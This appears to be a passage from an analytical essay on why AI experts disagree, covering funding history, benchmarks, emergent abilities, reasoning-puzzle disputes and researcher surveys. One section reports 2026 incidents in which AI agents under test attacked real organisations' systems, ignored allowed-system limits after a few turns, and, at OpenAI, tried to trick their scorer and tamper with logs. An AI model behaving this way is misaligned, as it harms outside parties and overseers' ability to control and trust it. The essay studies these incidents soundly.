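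Michie was not a neutral witness, and his accounts of Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh contradict each other. In his 1973 reply he implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot, but had not wanted anyone to operate it or the project's leaders to explain it. Either account supports the charge that Lighthill did not look closely.

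Michie objected to Lighthill's categories, but Agar found that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field in a 1964 survey for the council. The map was shaped like a dumb-bell, with automation at one end, the study of the nervous system at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from it, directly or indirectly. If so, Lighthill, an outsider, used Michie's own description of the field to argue that the middle was not worth funding.

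Lighthill's report also arrived during a quarrel within Edinburgh's AI group. According to the University of Edinburgh, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins were planning a brain research institute when Michie persuaded them to join him in Edinburgh. They wanted to understand the brain, while he was more interested in building intelligent machines. The university's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics* describes disagreements about the nature and aims of AI from the outset, and growing disharmony among the founders. Bushell adds some more ordinary causes: competition for access to computers, and arguments over who should do the administration after Gregory left in 1970. Other departments also resented the group. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, attributes their hostility to the group's publicity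 and light teaching duties.

Longuet-Higgins then supported much of Lighthill's case in his published reply. He agreed that the main justification for AI was the light it could throw on human thought, which was why he had gone into it, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for such work. But he thought that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software, and he had some sympathy with Sutherland's defence of basic research. His reply is therefore more mixed than Bushell's account, which places him firmly on Lighthill's side.

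The other respondents also tended to favour their own kind of work. Roger Needham of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory largely agreed with Lighthill, and argued that several ideas AI researchers took credit for had come from elsewhere in computing. Sutherland defended basic AI, but wrote that much of the British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and he criticised Edinburgh's postgraduate course. He may have been right about Edinburgh, but he worked at the other main British centre. The council had hired an outsider to avoid this dispute, but reopened it by asking insiders to comment.

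Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, and Michie recalled that many researchers who lost their jobs went abroad. But in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". The government returned to AI in the 1980s with a programme named after the industrialist John Alvey. Michie says its officials took care to avoid the words "artificial intelligence" and called the work "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

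### Experts on translation and speech

Michie thought the Americans had handled a similar decision better. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC, reported on machine translation. Its chairman, John Pierce, was a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, and he and his colleagues on the committee knew the technical area well. Michie argued that, whether or not the committee was right, linguists and computer scientists could be confident it had not reached its conclusion lightly.

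Critics of machine translation concluded that very large sums had produced little of practical use. Needham agreed that the technology had failed, but thought critics were wrong to dismiss it intellectually. Translation researchers had recognised early that a program must consider a sentence's meaning before it can finish analysing the grammar, a discovery that others later credited to AI.

Pierce was much harsher about speech recognition. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson describe a letter Pierce published in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America in 1969. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes to turn water into gasoline or extract gold from the sea. He observed that nobody attracts careless money by offering to make soap 10% cheaper, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and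 offers glamor."

Pierce's argument about incentives had some force, because funders did reward grand promises. But it could not show that speech recognition was impossible. The methods that had disappointed people relied mainly on rules of grammar and pronunciation from linguistics. An alternative, the hidden Markov model, already existed in the 1960s. It uses statistics from recorded speech to estimate which sequence of words most probably produced a series of sounds.

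Researchers at IBM also took up this approach, but many linguists disliked it. John Makhoul, who helped to build such a system at the company BBN Technologies, told Koch and Peterson that theory-minded linguists had derided it as "dumb engineering". Makhoul was recalling the views of opponents whose side had lost, and the linguists had some excuse, because computers at the time were too slow and recordings too few to train a large statistical model. Still, a funder who asked them for advice would have heard little in favour of the method that later worked.

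According to Koch and Peterson, Pierce's criticism largely ended American funding for computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition between 1972 and 1975. The expert committee that Michie admired therefore had much the same effect as the lay report he despised. Both times, the judges saw that the existing methods had failed, and funders then withdrew support from the whole problem, including methods that had barely been tried.

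### A test that needs no expert judge

ARPA, later renamed DARPA, remained the main American funder of AI into the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). For much of that time it had no good way to compare projects. According to a DARPA-commissioned history cited by Koch and Peterson, its programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded. Researchers kept a "code of silence" and did not embarrass one another in front of a manager. Managers instead relied on signs such as body language, nervousness and perspiration.

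Lighthill had suspected something similar in 1972, when he wrote that scientists with military funding often avoid disagreeing in public to protect the total budget. Unlike the British funder, which heard too many conflicting opinions, the American agency may not have heard enough disagreement. The American researchers also helped to plan the agency's future projects. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading symbolic researcher who attended the planning meetings, recalled them as wonderful but acknowledged that outsiders saw the system as political.

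By the mid-1980s Feigenbaum's own speciality, the expert system, was attracting heavy investment. An expert system draws conclusions from if-then rules that engineers collect from human specialists. It can fail absurdly when its engineers leave out something obvious. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule that men cannot have such diseases. When the systems fell short of their publicity, funding for symbolic AI collapsed.

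In 1985 a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed to spend a small budget on speech recognition in a new way. Researchers would compete on a common task, and the agency would judge them by their scores. The method works as follows:

1. The funder chooses a task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and a way to score it, such as the percentage of words that a system gets right.
2. Every team develops its system for the same task and can use whatever approach it prefers.
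3. The organisers run the systems on recordings that the teams have never seen.
4. They calculate each score by the same rule, and the teams have to share their methods afterwards.

An official can read the result without understanding grammar or statistics. The test recordings are new, so a team cannot win by adjusting its system to fit the answers. Every team gets the same recordings, so none can blame a bad result on a harder test. The competitors accept the test before they know who will win, which offers a way out of Collins's experimenter's regress.

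Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first speech contest in 1987. Koch and Peterson report that BBN's hidden Markov model narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical model won decisively. The two contests surprised everyone involved by settling a dispute that years of argument had not resolved.

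The scoring was not entirely neutral, because it treated all words alike. A system that left out "not" lost no more than one that left out "the", although leaving out "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. A linguist who wanted to explain how people understand speech could fairly say that the contest measured something else. But DARPA wanted working transcription, and counting words was a reasonable start. Neither school could judge the results any longer, and DARPA chose what they would compete at.

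Standard tests like these, which researchers call benchmarks, were not entirely new. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* dates the first ones to the late 1950s and their popularity to the late 1980s. It also notes that researchers later put their test sets on the internet for anyone to use. This made comparison much easier, but it removed the protection that unseen recordings had given the speech contests. Researchers who choose and run their own comparisons also have more chances to favour their own methods.

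DARPA changed its mind about neural networks in the same years, and by 1988 it was preparing seed grants for them. The speech contests cannot have settled the matter, because the winning models were statistical but were not neural networks. The failure of expert systems and the revival of neural networks that backpropagation had started are more likely reasons. The grants were for a two-year trial, so DARPA could change sides at little risk and without deciding who had been right in the 1960s.

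### How the scores came to favour one school

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks later helped to turn AI into a monoculture, a field devoted almost entirely to building larger neural networks. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including some of the officials who had introduced the contests. They also searched about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords associated with five approaches to machine learning, to estimate how fast papers on each appeared. Papers on neural networks began appearing much faster in 2013, the year after Hinton's group won the ImageNet contest. The rate for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

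The scores favoured neural networks because they measured accuracy but not how much data a method needed or whether people could understand how it worked. In the early years of machine learning, papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed which method learned most from little data. Tables that list only the final accuracy gradually replaced these graphs. A method could then win by a small margin even if it needed a thousand times more data.

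Careers and money then reinforced the reliance on benchmark scores. When journals and conferences expect a record result, a young researcher's safest plan is to slightly improve the current top-scoring method. Companies had a similar reason to be cautious. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power is the path of least resistance, because it guarantees some improvement while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. A later paper on the same research, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that large networks are so opaque that researchers find it hard to judge them without benchmarks, which makes the field even more dependent on them.

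The history supports only part of this argument. For about 25 years after the first speech contests, machine learning researchers used benchmarks and still worked on many different approaches, including decision trees, Bayesian models and support vector machines. Benchmarks alone therefore do not produce a monoculture. Koch and Peterson themselves point to other changes around 2012, when graphics chips made large networks practical, huge collections of labelled images became available, and technology companies began to spend heavily. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Counts of papers cannot separate the effect of benchmark scores from that of the chips and the money.

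A narrow field may still be right. Neural networks won on tasks that people outside the field wanted done, and Koch and Peterson acknowledge that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up control of their own agenda. But the counts show that the school with the best scores came to supply most of the field's papers, and therefore most of the experts a funder might later consult about whether the scores measured the right thing.

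In 2017, the researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. They were accepting an award for earlier work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. LeCun replied angrily that preferring weaker methods because they come with a theory is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. Both sides knew which methods scored best, but they disagreed about whether a good score was enough, and no benchmark could settle that.

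## Why do experts draw opposite conclusions from the same results?

Experts who accept the same figures can draw opposite conclusions because they have different ideas of what intelligence is or because they are answering different questions. Either kind of disagreement can arise without an ulterior motive, but an outsider can easily mistake it for loyalty to a school.

### One intelligence or many

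Oldenburg and colleagues trace many disputes in AI to two conceptions of intelligence, which they call realist and pluralist. Realists hold that a single process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that people can rank animals and machines by how close they come to it. Pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, each tied to the setting in which it developed, and that ranking animals and machines by intelligence makes no sense.

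Desert ants find their way home by tracking the direction and distance they have walked. This method suits featureless ground but would fail in a forest, so a pluralist concludes that there is no best way to navigate. A realist replies that ants and people use different means to solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. The pluralist answers that the shared problem exists only in the observer's mind.

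Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expressed the realist view as a formula in 2007. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π, where V_μ^π is the agent's expected reward in environment μ and w_μ is that environment's weight. Suppose there are only two environments, and one agent scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while another scores the reverse. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, their totals are 0.66 and 0.34. Swapping the weights reverses the ranking. A pluralist objects that no weights are correct, because the environments have no common scale.

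Oldenburg and colleagues list signs by which to recognise each view, including these:

| Sign | One capacity | Many capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Combine scores from many subjects | Report each subject separately |
| Comparisons | Rank systems, and even species | Reject such rankings as a category error |
| Scaling curves | Show progress towards general intelligence | Show improvement on particular benchmarks |
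| Failures | Need better engineering, more scale or more data | Reveal a fundamental mismatch |
| Main danger | A general AI that people cannot control | Present harms in particular settings |
| Preferred design | One general-purpose model | Specialised models |

They also allow for positions in between, such as giving separate scores for each subject together with an overall ranking.

The main example is the reception of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues tested it on many kinds of task and called it an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence. They attributed its remaining failures, such as poor planning, to missing components that further work could supply. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already criticised this kind of inference in 2021, quoting an engineer who compared it to claiming that the first monkey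 to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

The two conceptions also lead to different policies. Realists worry that a system with general abilities will pursue its goals in every domain, so they tend to favour regulating AI according to its capabilities. Pluralists are more concerned about lost jobs, misinformation and biased decisions in criminal justice, and they prefer separate rules for each use.

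Oldenburg and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not measure anyone's beliefs. They infer a researcher's conception of intelligence from the researcher's methods and interpretations, then use that conception to explain the same methods and interpretations. To avoid this circular reasoning, someone would have to ask researchers what they think intelligence is before showing them a result.

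The realist and pluralist conceptions also cut across the schools. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) reports that Newell and Simon, founders of symbolic AI, held that a system for manipulating symbols "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This is a realist claim, and many believers in large neural networks now make a similar one for a rival method. LeCun fits neither conception well. He treats the failures of language models as a fundamental mismatch, yet he is looking for a new general method rather than a collection of specialised ones. A realist or pluralist reading of a result is therefore weak evidence of loyalty to a school.

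Chauvet found that critics challenged the interpretation of AI's successes around 1958, 1988 and 2018, and that unexpected difficulties or stagnation usually followed. This pattern has been a poor forecast, because AI advanced faster after 2018 than before. But it shows that these arguments are much older than language models.

### How the choice of score can create a leap

Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If each step independently has probability p of success, the chance of completing the task is p^10.

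| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Researchers can accurately report the same system's results and still disagree about its progress because they use different measures. Counting correct steps shows steady progress, while counting completed tasks shows almost none until the system gets about 80% of steps right, and then a sharp rise.

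This arithmetic is central to a dispute that began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They asked whether further scaling might bring more such abilities. The question matters for safety because a developer can't prepare for a dangerous ability that arrives without warning.

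In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the suddenness came from the scoring. One of their examples was addition, where a test that demands the exact answer gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. Quanta Magazine reported that when the researchers measured how close the models came to the correct sequence of digits, the improvement was gradual and predictable. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage existed only because of the programmers' choice of metric. He suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable models.

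Other researchers then looked for sudden gains that would still appear under a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined how models performed on two multiple-choice exams, one of them in Chinese, at successive stages of training. One measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers and the correct values, 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. On a question with four options, an even guess scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 and a confident correct answer scores 0, with partial credit for partial confidence. Even on this measure, the models improved only after their error in predicting ordinary text had fallen below a certain level.

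*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a different kind of jump among models that learned addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure, their scores formed distinct clusters instead of spreading evenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers still can't say in general which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

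The worry about safety does not depend entirely on that question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, since a program that almost runs is of little use. It adds that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the leap. That would be too late to warn anyone, because they need the measure in advance to use the table above to predict when a system will start completing tasks.

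According to 박, LeCun made a related argument in Seoul, saying that AI evolves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI can suddenly appear and dominate humanity. But even if progress is gradual, the table shows how a modest improvement in each step can turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

The results in this dispute could do little to disprove either conception of intelligence. As Oldenburg and colleagues describe them, realists interpret sudden leaps as real cognitive emergence, while pluralists attribute them to the test, and each side already had its own explanation for smooth curves. The experiments made progress because they tested whether leaps disappear under a continuous score, a narrower claim that could have proved false.

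### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 a group at Apple published a much-disputed study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, distrusted the usual mathematics tests because their questions may have leaked into the training data. The models did worse on the 2025 edition of one American school competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on it. The group therefore used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

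- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row change places by sliding or jumping forwards. With n checkers of each colour, this takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.
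- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The minimum number of moves grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. To move n disks, a player must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum and adds one, so n disks take at least 2^n − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

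The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the moves. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, and compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same systems. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they wrote out less of their working, although they had room for more. Giving the models the solution method did not help. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

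Marcus, who had long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols, welcomed the study, which cites one of his books when calling for more research on how well models manipulate symbols. The best-known attack, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and blamed the collapse on the experiment's design. Lawsen thanked Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for comments. Lawsen also credited most of the writing to Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and an earlier Claude model was among those that had failed the puzzles.

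Lawsen's most damaging objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across the river, but the simulator scored the models' answers as failures. Apple's group removed these cases from a revised version. In its reply, the group wrote only that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" at that size, which is a weak way to admit the mistake. But the collapse remains after the correction, because the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

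The objection about output limits is weaker. A move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The limit was 64,000 tokens, enough for twelve disks (about 41,000) but not thirteen (about 82,000). But most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit. Lawsen, who had miscalculated the limit in an earlier version, acknowledged this and argued that the models chose to stop early. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A decision to stop early would explain an unfinished answer better than it would explain a mistake so near the start.

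A constant rate of occasional slips does not fit the models' results well, though such slips do add up over a long answer. Lawsen calculates that if each token is right with probability 0.9999, a 10,000-token answer is entirely right less than 37% of the time. At 0.999, the figure is below 0.005%. But if a model slipped at a constant rate and typically made its first mistake around move 40, it would complete a 31-move puzzle only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. It also made its first mistake sooner with twelve disks than with ten.

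Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues objected that programs for such puzzles probably appear in the training data, and that allowing tools would defeat the purpose of the test. They compared the test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, even though software can do it instantly.

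By this stage the two sides agreed on most of what the models had done. They disagreed about whether carrying out a long procedure without a mistake is part of reasoning or only what Lawsen called "typing". Neither experiment could settle this, because the two sides would have had to agree on what reasoning is before they could choose the right test of it. Collins's experimenter's regress describes much the same problem. The program is enough for someone who wants a puzzle solved, but an unexplained mistake at step 40 matters a great deal to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised through hundreds of steps.

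### What the proofs of 2026 settle

A year later, AI systems were solving problems that had no known answer to recall. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) described a proof by OpenAI's AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. AI also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

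These results refute the claim that AI can only repeat or recombine known answers, at least in mathematics. They are also strong evidence against the idea that the 2025 puzzle failures showed a fundamental barrier to difficult reasoning. The puzzle results may still be accurate for the models Apple's group tested, but those models are long out of date.

The proofs don't show how well AI reasons where nobody can quickly verify the answer. A mathematical system can check its work, discard a failed attempt and try again, while a doctor or diplomat seldom has such a check. The proofs also don't show whether a single model without tools can follow a long procedure reliably, which is what the puzzles tested.

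LeCun seems to have taken some account of this progress. In May 2026 Capacity, a technology publication, quoted him as saying AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". In Seoul that October, he exempted mathematics and software from his description of AI as replaying existing knowledge. The exemption fits the evidence, but it makes his general claim harder to test unless he says which achievement in another field would change his mind.

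### Agents that entered outside systems

The disagreement about risk is about the 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. LeCun, whose company is developing a rival approach, told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

People outside the rival schools have said similar things. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, described an incident at OpenAI as more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called AI "completely in our control" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*), but he sells the chips it runs on. There is some agreement inside the laboratories too. *After months of 'hell,'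 an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026) reported an OpenAI researcher's complaint about the wide divide between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers.

Anthropic at first held a view similar to LeCun's. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures. Its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models kept writing that their targets were simulated, and Anthropic thought they believed this.

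In September Anthropic withdrew this interpretation. A longer investigation had turned up a fourth incident and led it to conclude that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and they pursued their task recklessly, even when it could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

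The two readings contradict each other less than they seem to. LeCun says the agents did what people asked them to do, while Bengio uses "misalignment" for behaviour that people did not intend. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer to finish an exercise fits both descriptions. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Whether better isolation is enough depends on what the agents would have done if they had known their targets were real.

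Anthropic tried to find out by replaying parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with altered evidence:

- It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. They judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so after only 1% of its actions.
- It added signs that the system was real just before the model committed itself to a harmful plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way.
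- It added a plain statement that the target was on the public internet. The model then never attacked by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.
- It reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if three turns had passed.

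If the model had attacked only because it thought its target was simulated, making it doubt this should have made it more cautious. It didn't, which is evidence that leaky sandboxes alone don't explain the incident. But an unambiguous statement did stop the original attack, so whether the target was real or simulated made some difference to the model's behavior. An engineer could reasonably conclude that the test needed clearer instructions, but an agent that stops following a limit after three turns will be hard to control with instructions.

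The other models differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This behaviour fits LeCun's reading better. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, though it carried on in most replays.

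Two incidents elsewhere are harder to explain by poor isolation or obedience. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but the testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a leak was not the cause. At OpenAI, agents tried to trick the program that scored them and even to tamper with logs, as Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents may have been pursuing a high score, as their task required, but it is hard to argue that anyone asked them to tamper with logs. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. McKerchar wrote about containment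 before that investigation came out, but LeCun gave his interview a month after it.

Anthropic's evidence has weaknesses. The company was investigating its own products and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. The replays started partway through an incident, so some of the misbehaviour in them may have continued what the model had already done. Anthropic's conclusion supports its call to slow down AI development, but also requires it to admit to customers that its models can act recklessly. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic's interpretation changed between July and September while its business and general views on AI stayed much the same, so new evidence is the most likely explanation, although outside scrutiny had also grown.

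A cleaner experiment is difficult to design. Anthropic built a simulation of the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A test safe enough to run gives the agent good reason to think that nobody will get hurt, so researchers also need evidence from real incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones to find out why the agents acted as they did.

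## Do researchers' views on capability and danger follow their field?

Researchers' views on capability and danger follow their field to some extent. AI safety researchers worry more about catastrophe than other researchers, and people at the leading AI companies see fewer obstacles ahead than people at universities. But these divisions don't match the rivalry between schools very closely. Surveys of a field's members also can't show which of them already held these views when they joined.

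### Worry goes with belief in current methods

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses. "P(doom)" is researchers' informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Most of the people on the mailing list had published at the NeurIPS conference. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for six of the statements:

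| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
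| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who thought the risks overstated were more likely to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that someone can always switch them off. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, combines concern about catastrophe with the expectation that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. These are tendencies rather than separate camps, since Field links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, a level at which one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

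Safety researchers were the only group that leaned towards thinking existing methods could produce AGI. If loyalty to a school explained everything, the people who build AI for a living should have had the most faith in its methods. The result makes sense, because people have more reason to worry about AGI now if they expect current methods to produce it. LeCun also fits this pattern, since he is neither convinced by language models nor worried about extinction.

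The sample is very small, though. It included about ten safety researchers, and perhaps only seven of them rated these statements, because their averages are all sevenths (3.57 is 25/7, and 4.71 is 33/7). The industry averages are all fourteenths, which suggests 14 people. With ratings this varied, an average of 14 people has a standard error of about 0.3, so the gap of 0.11 between industry and academics could easily be chance. The gap of 1.17 between safety researchers and academics is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, and they may not be typical of their field.

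Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. One concept in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew more about it were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). The paper's familiarity figures are inconsistent, since only 21% had heard of the concept according to the abstract, but 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it according to a table. The 21% seems to be the share who knew it well or fairly well.

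A correlation like this could also arise because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field's survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that researchers are unworried only because nobody has explained the arguments to them.

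### How many researchers think scaling is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were in academia and 19% in corporate research. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented this as doubt about language models, although the question's wording was broader. The wording was also vague, because reasoning models had only recently appeared and respondents might have differed on whether they counted as a current approach.

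The society's respondents were probably more sympathetic to symbolic methods than most AI researchers are. They could choose which topics to answer questions about, and slightly over half chose reasoning. Of these, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. That share is high for a field whose papers are now mostly about neural networks, so the 76% may overstate the doubts of researchers elsewhere.

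Still, an earlier survey of a different group found even less faith in scaling. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues questioned researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They analysed the answers of 327 people who had recently published at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Half thought some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, which later language models have mostly done without.

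The respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. On average they guessed that 47% would have this much faith in scaling, nearly three times the true figure and the worst misjudgement in the survey. A single researcher's account of what the field thought would probably have been wrong, however confident the researcher was. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, at 20.9 percentage points, although even the most accurate group was off by 18.5.

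Researchers can doubt that scaling is sufficient and still think it has achieved something. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. A journalist could therefore have used the survey to support either an enthusiastic or a sceptical article.

Some of the differences were between academia and industry. Of the academics, 82% thought that private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. Differences by region and gender were about as large. Asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language, 61% of respondents in the United States said yes, compared with 31% in Europe, as did 58% of men and 37% of women. A difference between two schools may therefore come partly from their members' region and gender.

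### How the question affects the answer

Surveys about danger are even harder to compare. In 2023 AI Impacts, an organisation that focuses on existential risk, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%).

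These results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war this century, but most of them might still have named something else as their greatest worry.

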